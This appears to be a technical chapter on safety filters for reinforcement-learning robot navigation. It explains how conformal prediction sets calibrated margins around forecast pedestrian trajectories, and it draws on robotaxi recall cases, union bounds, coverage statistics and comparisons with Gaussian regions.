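# Safety filters for reinforcement-learning agents that use conformal intervals around predicted trajectories

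## Learned navigation, trajectory forecasts and safety filters

A safety filter is a component between a robot's controller and its motors. It lets through each action it classifies as safe and changes or replaces the rest. Engineers add such filters to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a rule for choosing actions by trial and error against a numerical reward. This training does not guarantee what the rule will do in any particular situation. A robot that moves among people needs a filter that accounts for where those people are about to go. Conformal predictive safety filters forecast people's positions and surround each forecast position with a region whose size depends on the errors of earlier forecasts.

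Some vehicles on public streets already plan their paths using forecasts of what other road users will do, and a bad forecast can cause a crash. On 8 April 2025 an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, hit a passenger car in Las Vegas. Nobody was hurt. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), filed with the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, traces the fault to the software's forecasts. At speeds above 40 mph, when another car edged out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep coming, and plan its path accordingly. According to the company's public statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*, the robotaxi slowed and steered right because its software predicted that the car would drive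 on. The car stopped instead, and the robotaxi braked hard but still hit it. The filing describes the other car as creeping forward, while the statement describes it as "quickly approaching". Zoox paused its driverless service, found the cause within three days and updated the software on all 270 affected vehicles.

Slowing down was appropriate in either case, but steering right was appropriate only if the software's forecast was correct. Zoox did not disclose in the filing how it had built or trained the planner, so the crash is not evidence about reinforcement learning in particular. But any controller that plans ahead can have the same weakness if it relies on a single forecast and makes no allowance for error.

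### What a navigation policy learns

A robot's policy is the learned rule that maps its observations to actions, and the nominal action is the one the policy proposes before any safety check. One policy, GA3C-CADRL, recurs in the work on conformal filters. *Motion Planning Among Dynamic, Decision-Making Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Chen and How, 2018) introduced it, and *Collision Avoidance in Pedestrian-Rich Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Chen and How, 2021) analysed it at greater length. CADRL stands for "collision avoidance with deep reinforcement learning", and GA3C is the training algorithm.

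In its simulated world, every agent is a disc on a plane. The policy receives four numbers about its own disc (distance to the goal, preferred speed, heading and radius) and seven about each neighbour, covering relative position, velocity, size and distance. It does not receive the neighbours' goals. Because the number of neighbours varies and a neural network normally needs a fixed-length input, a recurrent network, which reads a sequence item by item and keeps a running memory, processes the neighbours one at a time. It starts with the farthest so that the nearest is the most recent in memory. The output is a probability for each of 11 actions, which combine a speed (the preferred speed, half of it, or zero) with a heading change of at most 30 degrees. In use, the robot carries out the most probable action.

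The reward depends on $d$, the gap in metres to the closest other agent:

$$
R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{at the goal}\\ -0.1+d/2 & \text{if } 0<d<0.2\\ -0.25 & \text{if } d<0 \text{ (a collision)}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
$$

Training discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step, so a goal reached one step later counts 3% less. There is no separate penalty for time.

Everett and colleagues first trained the network to imitate an older policy for a few minutes, because an untrained network moves at random and almost never reaches a goal, so it has nothing to learn from. They then used reinforcement learning over about two million simulated episodes, at first with two to four agents and later with two to ten. Some of the other agents ran the same policy, some stood still, and some ignored the agents around them.

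The reward discourages collisions but sets no limit on how often they happen. Suppose a policy collides in a share $p$ of its runs, at about the moment when it would otherwise have arrived. Relative to a clean arrival at that step, it earns $(1-p)-0.25p = 1-1.25p$ on average. A slower policy that never collides and arrives one step later earns 0.97. The two tie at $p=0.024$, so under this reward, saving a single step offsets a collision in roughly one run out of forty. Earlier collisions reduce the return somewhat more, which lowers this break-even rate but not to zero, and a harsher penalty has the same effect. Everett and colleagues left the tuning of numbers such as −0.25 to future work, but no finite penalty would guarantee a limit on the collision rate. Training also maximises an average over simulated encounters, which can be high even if one kind of encounter goes badly every time.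 Once the robot is running, nothing checks the chosen action.

Everett and colleagues tested the 2018 policy in 500 random scenarios for each number of agents. It had no collisions with two or three agents, but collisions occurred in 0.8% of the scenarios with four agents, 3.2% with eight, and 2.4% with ten in a larger area. A version trained with at most four agents collided in 8.6% of the ten-agent scenarios, so the result depends heavily on how closely training resembles the test. The zeros are only estimates, because a policy that collides in 0.6% of such scenarios would still complete 500 of them without a collision about one time in twenty. *Multi-agent Motion Planning for Dense and Dynamic Environments via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that GA3C-CADRL performs much worse in dense scenes and proposes a different, more conservative reward. The new reward increased the number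 of successful runs, but it bounds collisions no better than the old one did.

The policy has also driven a small ground robot among pedestrians at walking speed, but Everett and colleagues acknowledge that learned methods "typically lack the guarantees" that safety-critical uses require. The difficulty is deciding what to assume about other agents. An unrealistic assumption voids the guarantee, while an overcautious one degrades the robot's performance. Every method in the following chapters has to balance these two risks.

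The usual non-learned baseline is ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), a geometric rule by Jur van den Berg and colleagues. At each step, an agent changes its preferred velocity as little as needed to avoid collisions within a set time, assuming the others keep their present course. The rule is reciprocal because each agent makes only its share of the correction and relies on the other to make the rest. It is quick to compute but does not predict changes in velocity. Everett and colleagues had to enlarge the ORCA agents' radii by 5% to compensate for numerical errors. Without this change, more than half of the ten-agent runs ended in a collision, but with it more agents got stuck. In 100 scenarios with four agents of 0.5 m radius, ORCA with the enlarged radii collided in nine and got stuck in three, compared with a single collision for GA3C-CADRL. However, in *Conformal Predictive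 Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023) found fewer collisions with ORCA than with GA3C-CADRL in the same simulator, with different vehicle dynamics and neighbours that followed another learned policy.

### What a safety filter does

Let $x_t$ be the state of the robot and its surroundings at step $t$, let $u_t$ be the nominal action, and let $S(x_t)$ be the set of actions that the filter's check accepts in that state. A safety filter is a function $F$ with

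$$
F(x_t,u_t)=\begin{cases}u_t & \text{if } u_t\in S(x_t)\\ \text{some other action in } S(x_t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
$$

The main difficulty is determining $S$. An action that does no harm now can still make a collision unavoidable two seconds later, so the check must establish that the robot can continue safely after the action. The check uses a model of the robot and the world, and "safe" means safe according to that model. If $S(x_t)$ is empty, the filter's problem is infeasible, meaning that no action or plan satisfies all the constraints. The designer must prepare a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking, for this case.

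The oldest way to build a filter is to switch to the fallback whenever the nominal action fails the check. Strawn and colleagues trace safety filters to the Simplex architecture, which Danbing Seto, Bruce Krogh, Lui Sha and Alongkrit Chutinan presented in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade control software while the system runs. A new, unproven controller acts as long as the system stays in a region from which an older, trusted controller can still recover. The trusted controller takes over at the edge of that region. Engineers then have to verify only the trusted controller and the switch, which is useful when the new controller is a neural network.

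The simplest case is a robot driving towards a wall at 2 m/s, the top preferred speed in GA3C-CADRL's training, that can brake at 2 m/s². Stopping from speed $v$ with deceleration $a$ takes a time $v/a$ and a distance $v^2/(2a)$, here one second and one metre. If the filter runs ten times a second, the robot covers 0.2 m between checks. The filter can pass a full-speed action if the wall is at least 1.2 m away, because the robot will still have a metre in which to stop at the next check. If the wall is closer, the filter brakes. Each tenth of a second of delay in the sensors or brakes adds 0.2 m to this threshold.

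Full braking is a blunt response when a slight turn would have been enough. A gentler kind of filter looks for the smallest change to the nominal action that satisfies the constraints, and for this it borrows from model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead by optimisation, carries out the first step, and then plans again from the new state. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, state the basic problem as

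$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}}\ & \lVert u_t-v_0\rVert^2\\
\text{subject to}\ & z_0=x_t,\quad z_{k+1}=f(z_k,v_k),\\
& v_k\in U,\quad z_k\in X,\quad z_N\in X_{\text{term}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $f$ is a model of how the robot moves, the $z_k$ are the states it forecasts for a plan $v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}$, $U$ is the set of actions the motors can carry out, and $X$ is the set of permitted states. The terminal set $X_{\text{term}}$ contains states in which a known backup controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely; in the wall example, the controller only has to keep the robot still. The objective depends only on $v_0$, and the later actions are included to show that the robot can still reach $X_{\text{term}}$ without leaving $X$. If the nominal action $u_t$ can begin such a plan, the best choice is $v_0=u_t$, which makes the objective zero and leaves the action unchanged.

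The plan also serves as a backup. If the solver finds no solution at the next step, Gronauer and colleagues have the robot follow the rest of the previous plan, which leads to $X_{\text{term}}$. With an exact model, this fallback is available at every step, so one feasible plan at the start guarantees that the robot can always continue safely. The engineers of a Simplex system have to work out the recovery region in advance, whereas this optimisation checks at each step whether recovery is possible from the current state. Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger developed the method, first for linear systems, and generalised it to nonlinear ones in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2021).

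Control barrier functions reach a similar end without a plan. The designer supplies a function $h$ of the state that is positive where the robot is safe and negative where it is not. For the wall, the gap minus the stopping distance will serve. The filter then picks the action closest to the nominal one for which

$$
h(x_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,h(x_t),\qquad 0<\alpha\le 1 .
$$

Since $h$ may lose at most a fraction $\alpha$ of its value per step, it never falls below zero if it starts above zero. A small $\alpha$ makes the robot slow down earlier and more gradually. The filter needs little computation, and the main difficulty is finding a valid $h$. Strawn and colleagues give this as one reason why such filters are hard to design for a new system and can restrict it too much.

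Both methods assume a good model. Gronauer and colleagues relaxed this assumption by learning the model from data that a safe but mediocre controller had collected. They trained several neural networks, each of which forecasts an ellipsoid of possible states for every future step, and accepted a plan only if every ellipsoid from every network stayed within the permitted states. In their experiments, this led to significantly fewer violations than constrained reinforcement learning (training that holds a separate safety cost to a set limit), and to none once they added a rough model of the physics. The guarantee still holds only if the true trajectory lies within the networks' combined forecasts. The researchers call this assumption very strong because a learned model is reliable only where it has had data. The conformal filter also puts a region of uncertainty around a forecast, but it forecasts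 the motion of other people rather than the robot's own.

A filter can also be a neural network. Strawn and colleagues train one to output a sequence of actions that keeps the robot close to the path the policy would have taken and away from where other agents are likely to be. No optimisation is then needed at run time. However, the network meets the definition given above only loosely, because its constraints are imposed as penalties during training. It may violate them slightly or change an action that was already safe.

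A safety filter differs from both a reward penalty and a planner that replaces the policy. A reward penalty changes the policy's weights during training, while a filter leaves the weights alone and is applied to every action when the robot is in use. Gronauer and colleagues make this distinction using a survey of safe learning in robotics by Lukas Brunke and colleagues, which separates methods that certify safety from methods that encourage it. Constrained reinforcement learning belongs to the second group because it keeps violations below a threshold on average. MPC can drive a robot without a separate policy if its objective includes reaching the goal. A filter's objective contains only the distance to the nominal action, so if the policy proposes to stand still in a safe place, the robot stands still. Strawn and colleagues argue for keeping the policy and filter separate because a filter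 can be added to an existing policy that nobody is able or willing to retrain.

### From a wall to a person

Suppose the robot is approaching a person instead of the wall, and the person is walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. The filter from the earlier example brakes when the gap is 1.2 m. In $t$ seconds of braking, the robot travels $2t-t^2$ metres and the person walks $1.5t$ metres, so they collide after 0.39 seconds, with the robot still moving at 1.2 m/s.

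A larger threshold solves only part of this problem. If the robot starts to brake at 2.5 m, it stops just as the person reaches it. If it starts at 3.5 m, it stops with a metre to spare, but someone looking at a phone covers that metre in two-thirds of a second. A stationary robot stays safe from a wall, but it is safe from a person only if the person stops or walks around it. Standing still therefore no longer belongs in $X_{\text{term}}$, so the argument that one feasible plan guarantees all later ones fails. Some roboticists settle for a weaker aim called passive safety, which requires the robot to be already at rest if there is contact. This may be acceptable for a delivery robot on a pavement, but it is less so for a car that has stopped across a traffic lane.

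The filter could assume the worst case, that anyone may set off in any direction at, say, 2 m/s. In the one second the robot takes to brake, a person could then reach any point within two metres. To drive at full speed, the robot would need three metres of clear floor between itself and anyone ahead, and about two metres between itself and anyone it passes, before counting the width of either body. Few corridors have that much room, and people were never going to enter most of the space this assumption rules out. Someone crossing to the left will soon be out of the way, and someone walking ahead at the robot's own speed is hardly an obstacle. A filter that forecasts these movements can let the robot use that space, but its safety then depends on how accurate the forecasts are.

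### Forecasting where people will go

A trajectory predictor is a model that forecasts the future positions of other agents from their past positions. The number of future steps that it forecasts and the filter checks is the prediction horizon $H$. The simplest predictor takes everyone to be standing still and relies on frequent replanning. The next simplest extends the present velocity $v_t$ in a straight line,

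$$
\hat y_{t+h}=y_t+h\,\Delta t\,v_t ,
$$

where $y_t$ is the present position, $\hat y_{t+h}$ the forecast for $h$ steps ahead, and $\Delta t$ the length of a step. Over a few tenths of a second this is hard to fault. Its errors grow with the horizon, and they grow fastest in the encounters that matter, when two parties adjust to each other. ORCA makes this assumption, and so did the predecessors of GA3C-CADRL, which projected every neighbour one second ahead before they chose an action. Everett and colleagues give an example of what it did to them. A robot had correctly learned that the quick route was to pass behind another moving agent. The constant-velocity check marked that route as a collision, because it left out that the other agent would probably adjust its own speed, and the robot took a slower line that was worse for both. A poor forecast can thus cost time as well as safety.

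Recurrent networks learn the pattern of movement from recordings. Strawn and colleagues use the same type of network that GA3C-CADRL has at its input, the long short-term memory or LSTM, but over time instead of over neighbours: it reads the positions up to the present and returns the next $H$. Training picks the predictor $Y$ with the smallest average squared error over a set $D$ of recorded trajectories,

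$$
\min_Y\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\bigl\lVert y^{(i)}_{t+1:t+H}-Y\bigl(y^{(i)}_{0:t}\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2 .
$$

Such a network can learn that people slow down before a turn or swerve around each other, but it still predicts only one position per step, with no estimate of how far off it might be. Also, if a person at a fork goes left half the time and right half the time, the forecast with the smallest average squared error lies in the middle, where the person will never be. The car in the Las Vegas driveway posed the same kind of problem, since it might have pulled out or stopped.

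Building more knowledge into the predictor does not remove the risk. On 23 March 2023, a Cruise driverless car ran into the back of a San Francisco articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint, at about 10 mph, without injuries. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car had detected both sections as the bus pulled out, but the rear section then hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the software kept forecasting that the hidden front section would move forward and the rear would follow, and the car braked too late. The software's assumption that the rear of a bus follows the front is correct in general. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* adds that the fleet had driven over a million miles without a human driver and encountered such buses every day, with no other collision from this cause. A predictor's average error over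 all those miles would have given little hint of the problem.

*Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Ou and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 works on planning among moving obstacles, most of them from 2015 to 2025. It divides planners that search by random sampling into reactive methods, which respond only to current sensor readings, and active methods, which forecast where obstacles will go. Reactive planners are fast but short-sighted. Active planners can avoid trouble before it develops, but they do worse in dense or fast-changing scenes, where forecasts are hardest to make, and they can become overly conservative when the forecasts are uncertain. At the extreme, the forecast paths fill the available space and the robot stops moving, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. The survey also notes a trend towards hybrid systems, which combine a learned component, often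 the forecaster, with a classical planner. A forecast-based safety filter on a learned policy is also a hybrid, in which both the policy and the forecasts are learned.

To bring forecasts into the smallest-change filter, the designer adds a constraint for every neighbour $j$ and every step $h$ up to the horizon:

$$
\lVert p_{t+h}-\hat y^{\,j}_{t+h}\rVert\ \ge\ \epsilon ,
$$

where $p_{t+h}$ is the robot's planned position and $\epsilon$ the smallest distance that counts as safe. In this form the filter takes each forecast for the truth, as Zoox's software did. It needs an extra margin $C_h$ on the right-hand side, large enough to cover the predictor's likely error $h$ steps ahead and small enough to leave the robot somewhere to go. A designer could guess at $C_h$, or derive it from an assumption that the errors follow a bell curve. Conformal prediction obtains it from the predictor's own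 recorded errors.

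## Conformal intervals around a predicted trajectory

Conformal prediction sets the margin around a forecast. The user chooses a failure probability $\delta$, for example 0.01, and the method gives a radius $C$ such that a person's true position lies within $C$ of the forecast with probability at least $1-\delta$.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the method to work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues in the late 1990s. The method works with any trajectory predictor and assumes nothing about the shape of the errors. A poor predictor gets a large radius, but the probability still holds. The method does need a set of recorded trajectories that resemble the new one in a precise sense.

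### One forecast step

The engineer first splits the recordings in two, which is why this version of the method has the name split conformal prediction. One part trains the predictor. The other part is the calibration set, $n$ trajectories that play no role in training. For each of them, the engineer gives the predictor the positions up to time $t$ and compares its forecast for $h$ steps ahead with where the person went. The distance between the two is the nonconformity score, a number for how wrong the forecast was:

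$$
R^{(i)}=\bigl\lVert y^{(i)}_{t+h}-\hat y^{(i)}_{t+h}\bigr\rVert,\qquad i=1,\dots,n .
$$

To get from the scores to a radius, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, sort them from smallest to largest, add an infinite score at the end of the list, and take the $p$-th smallest:

$$
C=R_{(p)},\qquad p=\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil ,\qquad R_{(n+1)}=\infty .
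$$

The half-brackets mean rounding up. The conformal interval is the set of positions within $C$ of the forecast. In the plane this is a disc, and the word "interval" comes from the one-dimensional case.

Suppose there are 19 calibration trajectories and $\delta=0.1$. Then $p=\lceil 20\times 0.9\rceil=18$. If the three largest errors are 0.41 m, 0.52 m and 0.90 m, the radius is the 18th smallest error, 0.52 m.

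To see why this works, let $R$ be the score of the new trajectory, which nobody can compute until the person has moved, and assume for the moment that no two scores are equal. $R$ is at most $C$ exactly when fewer than $p$ calibration scores lie below it, in other words when $R$ is among the $p$ smallest of all $n+1$ scores. The $n+1$ scores can stand in $(n+1)!$ different orders, and $n!$ of these put the new score at any given rank. If all orders are equally likely, each rank has probability $n!/(n+1)!=1/(n+1)$, a calculation that *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets out in more detail. Hence

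$$
P(R\le C)=\frac{p}{n+1}\ \ge\ 1-\delta .
$$

With 19 trajectories, this probability is 18/20, or exactly 90%. Ties between scores can only raise it. Without ties, rounding up adds less than $1/(n+1)$ to it, so the interval is hardly larger than this predictor's errors require.

The formula uses $n+1$ because it counts the new trajectory along with the $n$ calibration trajectories, and the guarantee fails if $n$ is used instead. With ten calibration errors and $\delta=0.1$, the formula gives $p=\lceil 9.9\rceil=10$, and a new error is no larger than the tenth smallest calibration error with probability 10/11, or 91%. Using $n$ would give $p=9$ and lower the probability to 9/11, or 82%, which is below the required 90%.

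The proof uses exchangeability only to treat all orders of the scores as equally likely. Trajectories are exchangeable if reordering them, including the new one, would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Independent recordings from one population are exchangeable, although the proof doesn't require independence. If the calibration set contains only commuters who walk in straight lines and the robot then meets children playing, the new score is more likely to rank near the top, and the true coverage falls below $1-\delta$. The same happens if the engineer calibrates on the training set, because a neural network's errors are usually smaller on data it was fitted to.

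The exchangeability assumption applies to whole trajectories. Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein (2026) point out in *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* that the positions within a trajectory may depend on each other in any way. But a thousand frames of one person walking across a square count as a single calibration example, because the error in one frame largely determines the error in the next.

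### Several steps

A safety filter checks every step up to the prediction horizon $H$, so the true trajectory must stay inside all $H$ intervals. Coverage of 90% at each step is not enough, because if the misses were independent, the trajectory would stay inside ten such intervals only about 35% of the time.

Lindemann and colleagues solve this with the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. They calibrate each step on its own, with a failure probability of $\delta/H$ instead of $\delta$. Then

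$$
P(\text{at least one step missed})\ \le\ \sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\delta}{H}=\delta .
$$

The bound holds however the errors depend on each other. It is exact only if no trajectory has more than one miss, which is unrealistic. Someone who turns unexpectedly at the second step is usually far from the forecast at the third and fourth steps too, and the bound counts each of these misses separately.

In the example with 19 trajectories and $\delta=0.1$, predicting two steps allows each a failure probability of 0.05. This gives $p=\lceil 20\times 0.95\rceil=19$, so each step uses its largest calibration error. Predicting three steps allows each only 0.033, which gives $p=\lceil 19.33\rceil=20$. The 20th entry is infinite, so the interval covers the whole plane and leaves the robot no safe position. Choosing a different rank would not help, because a new error exceeds the largest of 19 earlier ones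 with probability 1/20. Without further assumptions, 19 trajectories therefore cannot guarantee a failure probability below 5% per step with a finite interval.

The general requirement follows from the condition that $p$ be at most $n$:

$$
(n+1)\Bigl(1-\frac{\delta}{H}\Bigr)\le n
\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad
n\ \ge\ \frac{H}{\delta}-1 .
$$

The alternative is to give each trajectory a single score, its largest error over all steps:

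$$
R^{(i)}=\max_{h=1,\dots,H}\ \frac{\bigl\lVert y^{(i)}_{t+h}-\hat y^{(i)}_{t+h}\bigr\rVert}{\sigma_h}.
$$

The largest error is below a threshold exactly when all the errors are, so one threshold $C$ covers the whole path, and the rank argument applies without dividing $\delta$ among the time steps. With 19 trajectories and $\delta=0.1$, the radius comes from the 18th smallest score for any horizon length. A finite radius requires at least $1/\delta-1$ trajectories.

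| Smallest calibration set for a finite radius | $\delta=0.1$ | $\delta=0.05$ | $\delta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, or any number with the largest-error score | 9 | 19 | 99 |
| 10 steps, union bound | 99 | 199 | 999 |
| 20 steps, union bound | 199 | 399 | 1,999 |

At these sizes, the radius equals the largest score in the calibration set, so a single unusual recording can determine it, and getting a stable radius requires considerably more data.

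The numbers $\sigma_h$ put the errors at different steps on a common scale, and the radius at step $h$ is $\sigma_h C$. Forecasts get worse further into the future, so without this scaling the last step would almost always have the largest error, and the first step would get the same wide radius as the last. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas, 2024) sets $\sigma_h$ to the largest error at that step in the training data. The guarantee holds for any positive values that do not depend on the calibration scores or the new trajectory, and poorly chosen values only make some of the discs larger than necessary.

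A robot also makes a new forecast at every step, which multiplies the number of intervals. Lindemann and colleagues prove joint coverage either for all the forecasts made at the start of a mission or for the one-step forecasts made at each moment. Stamouli and colleagues cover every forecast with one score, the largest error over all moments and future steps. A mission of 20 steps has 210 pairs of moments and future steps. With $\delta=0.1$, a union bound over these pairs would need 2,099 calibration trajectories, compared with 9 for the single score. In their experiments, Stamouli and colleagues also obtained tighter regions than Lindemann and colleagues.

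How much the largest-error score narrows the intervals depends on the data. Weisman and colleagues compared it with the union bound on simulated systems over 100 steps with $\delta=0.05$. Its intervals were 6% and 9% narrower in two linear systems and almost the same width in two nonlinear ones. The approaches differed more in how much data they needed. The union bound required at least 1,999 calibration trajectories, so the researchers used 10,000 for it and 1,000 for the other methods. In the same experiments, a method that set aside a tenth of its data to learn the best $\sigma_h$ produced wider intervals than one without scaling. Those systems received a new measurement at every step, so their errors probably grew less than those of a forecast several seconds ahead, where scaling is more useful.

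### Several people

With $N$ people in view, the engineer can again choose between a union bound, now over $N\times H$ intervals, and a single score. Lindemann and colleagues suggest taking the largest error over all the people at each step. Adding the maximum over steps gives one score for the whole scene:

$$
R^{(i)}=\max_{j=1,\dots,N}\ \max_{h=1,\dots,H}\ \frac{\bigl\lVert y^{j,(i)}_{t+h}-\hat y^{\,j,(i)}_{t+h}\bigr\rVert}{\sigma_h}.
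$$

For five people and three steps with $\delta=0.1$, the union bound requires 149 recorded scenes and the single score requires nine. In the small example with 19 recordings, the radius is still the 18th score, provided each recording covers a whole scene. Counting five people in 19 scenes as 95 separate examples would be a mistake, because prediction errors tend to be large at the same time for people who walk together or avoid the same obstacle.

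The single score has disadvantages too. Everyone in the scene gets a disc of the same size, even people whose movements are easy to forecast. The maximum also tends to grow with the number of people, so a radius calibrated on scenes with five people may be too small for scenes with eight.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) takes the largest error over all the people and the whole interaction, separately for each number of steps ahead. The guarantee then holds throughout the interaction for one-step forecasts, separately for two-step forecasts, and so on. Covering all forecast lengths at once would need a further maximum or a union bound.

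### Between the steps

All these intervals apply only at the sampling times. Alvarez, Sesia and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling*, warn that a system can appear safe at every observation and still violate a safety requirement in between. They close the gap with a limit $L$ on speed. If a person is within $r_k$ of the forecast $\hat y_k$ at time $t_k$ and never moves faster than $L$, then at any later time $s$ before the next sample $t_{k+1}$,

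$$
\lVert y_s-\hat y_k\rVert\le r_k+L(s-t_k)
\quad\text{and}\quad
\lVert y_s-\hat y_{k+1}\rVert\le r_{k+1}+L(t_{k+1}-s).
$$

The person must be where these two discs overlap. Common pedestrian datasets contain one position every 0.4 s. For people who move at up to 2 m/s, the radius of each disc has to be 0.4 m larger halfway between two samples. A filter that checks only the sampled positions leaves out this addition, which is large compared with a radius of half a metre.

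If the engineer estimates the speed limit from data, and the estimate is too low with probability $\alpha$, the coverage guarantee falls from $1-\delta$ to $1-\delta-\alpha$. Sampled positions also understate a person's top speed, since a short burst can fall between two samples. Alvarez and colleagues correct for this using some recordings at a higher sampling rate, but they have to assume that the speed these recordings still miss is typically smaller than the extra speed they reveal.

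### Average coverage and the calibration set in hand

The probability in the conformal guarantee is an average over random draws of both the new trajectory and the calibration set. An engineer, however, calibrates once and uses the resulting radius for months. If the calibration set happened to contain unusually predictable people, the radius will be too small that whole time.

The size of this effect is known exactly when the trajectories are independent draws from one distribution and the scores have no ties. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the result, which Vovk first derived: given the calibration set, coverage is a random quantity with the distribution

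$$
\text{Beta}(n+1-l,\ l),\qquad l=\lfloor (n+1)\delta\rfloor ,
$$

where the lower half-brackets mean rounding down. The reason is short. Replace each score by the share of the population with a smaller score. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the errors. The coverage of the radius $R_{(p)}$ is the $p$-th smallest of $n$ such random numbers, and its distribution is the Beta distribution above.

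The mean coverage is $p/(n+1)$, as in the rank argument. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee controls only this mean, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives low coverage. In the example with 19 trajectories, coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. About one calibration set in twelve gives coverage below 80%.

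With $n=1000$ and $\delta=0.01$, coverage follows a Beta(991, 10) distribution, and its standard deviation falls to 0.3 percentage points, almost a third of the 1% failure rate. About 46% of calibration sets give coverage below 99%, and about 7% give a failure rate above 1.5%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend roughly 1,000 calibration points for most purposes, but they illustrate this with $\delta=0.1$, where that number keeps coverage between about 88% and 92%. Achieving the same relative precision for a 1% failure rate requires about eleven times as many points.

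To make a claim about the calibration set in hand, an engineer can pick a higher-ranked score. Binny and Dixit do this for trajectory forecasts. They choose a second probability, the chance of drawing a bad calibration set, and use the corresponding lower quantile of the Beta distribution as the guaranteed coverage. With 1,000 trajectories and $\delta=0.01$, the ordinary method takes the 991st score. Taking the 996th instead ensures that 97% of calibration sets give at least 99% coverage.

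Reversing the calculation gives the number of calibration trajectories to collect. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) obtains this number from the inverse of the Beta distribution, and *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) tabulates the sizes that keep coverage within a chosen distance of its target. Guaranteeing 99% coverage with 95% confidence takes at least 299 calibration trajectories, while 99 are enough to guarantee 99% coverage on average.

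Even with a very large calibration set, coverage is still averaged over situations. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. Intervals that always cover the larger group and never cover the smaller one have 90% coverage overall. A robot's intervals could therefore meet their coverage target but fail to cover the paths of nearly everyone who turns, because most people walk straight ahead.

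### Gaussian regions

Many trajectory predictors already come with a measure of their own uncertainty. Instead of a single position, they output a Gaussian distribution, the two-dimensional bell curve, with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes the spread in each direction. If the distribution is correct, the true position $y$ satisfies

$$
(y-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu)\ \le\ -2\ln\delta
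$$

with probability $1-\delta$. The left-hand side is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures the error in units of the predicted spread. For a correct Gaussian in the plane, it follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and this gives the bound on the right. If the spread is the same in all directions, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the region is a disc of radius $2.15\,\sigma$ for $\delta=0.1$ and $3.03\,\sigma$ for $\delta=0.01$.

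This approach needs no calibration set, gives a region for any $\delta$, however small, and lets the region grow or shrink with each forecast. But the probability is right only if the errors are Gaussian and the predictor reports their spread correctly. Conformal prediction requires neither condition, though it does need enough exchangeable data.

A Gaussian error model can make the disc too large at one coverage level and too small at another. Suppose that 95% of people roughly follow the forecast, with errors of standard deviation 0.2 m in each direction, and 5% change their minds, with a standard deviation of 1 m. A single Gaussian with the correct overall spread has $\sigma=0.30$ m. Its 90% disc has a radius of 0.64 m, although 0.48 m would be enough. Its 99% disc has a radius of 0.90 m and misses 3.3% of people; covering 99% would take 1.79 m. The few large errors inflate the overall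 spread, but they also reach much farther than they would under a Gaussian. As the calibration set grows, the conformal radius approaches the correct value for the chosen $\delta$, which is 0.48 m for 90% coverage and 1.79 m for 99%.

Weisman and colleagues measured such failures for the Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that tracks a moving system from noisy measurements and represents its uncertainty as a Gaussian. They simulated four systems with a one-dimensional state and aimed for a 5% failure rate, first for single steps and then for whole trajectories of 100 steps. Their Gaussian intervals for trajectories used the union bound. The simplest of their conformal methods rescales the filter's Gaussian region, with a nonconformity score based on the squared Mahalanobis distance.

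| Simulated system | Steps missed, Gaussian | Steps missed, conformal | Trajectories missed, Gaussian | Trajectories missed, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Gaussian noise | 5.0% | 4.9% | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| Linear, heavier-tailed noise | 4.7% | 5.0% | 13.8% | 4.7% |
| Nonlinear | 15.8% | 5.0% | 67.5% | 4.7% |
| Nonlinear, filter uses a wrong model | 90.8% | 4.9% | 100% | 4.8% |

The results for the system with heavier-tailed noise resemble those for the people who change their minds. Its Gaussian intervals look correct at the 5% level, but the union bound relies on a failure rate of 0.05% per step, and a Gaussian underestimates errors that far out in the tail. When the motion model was wrong, the single-step Gaussian intervals missed nine times out of ten. The conformal intervals had to be three times as wide, but they kept their coverage because the calibration errors came from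 the same filter with the same wrong model.

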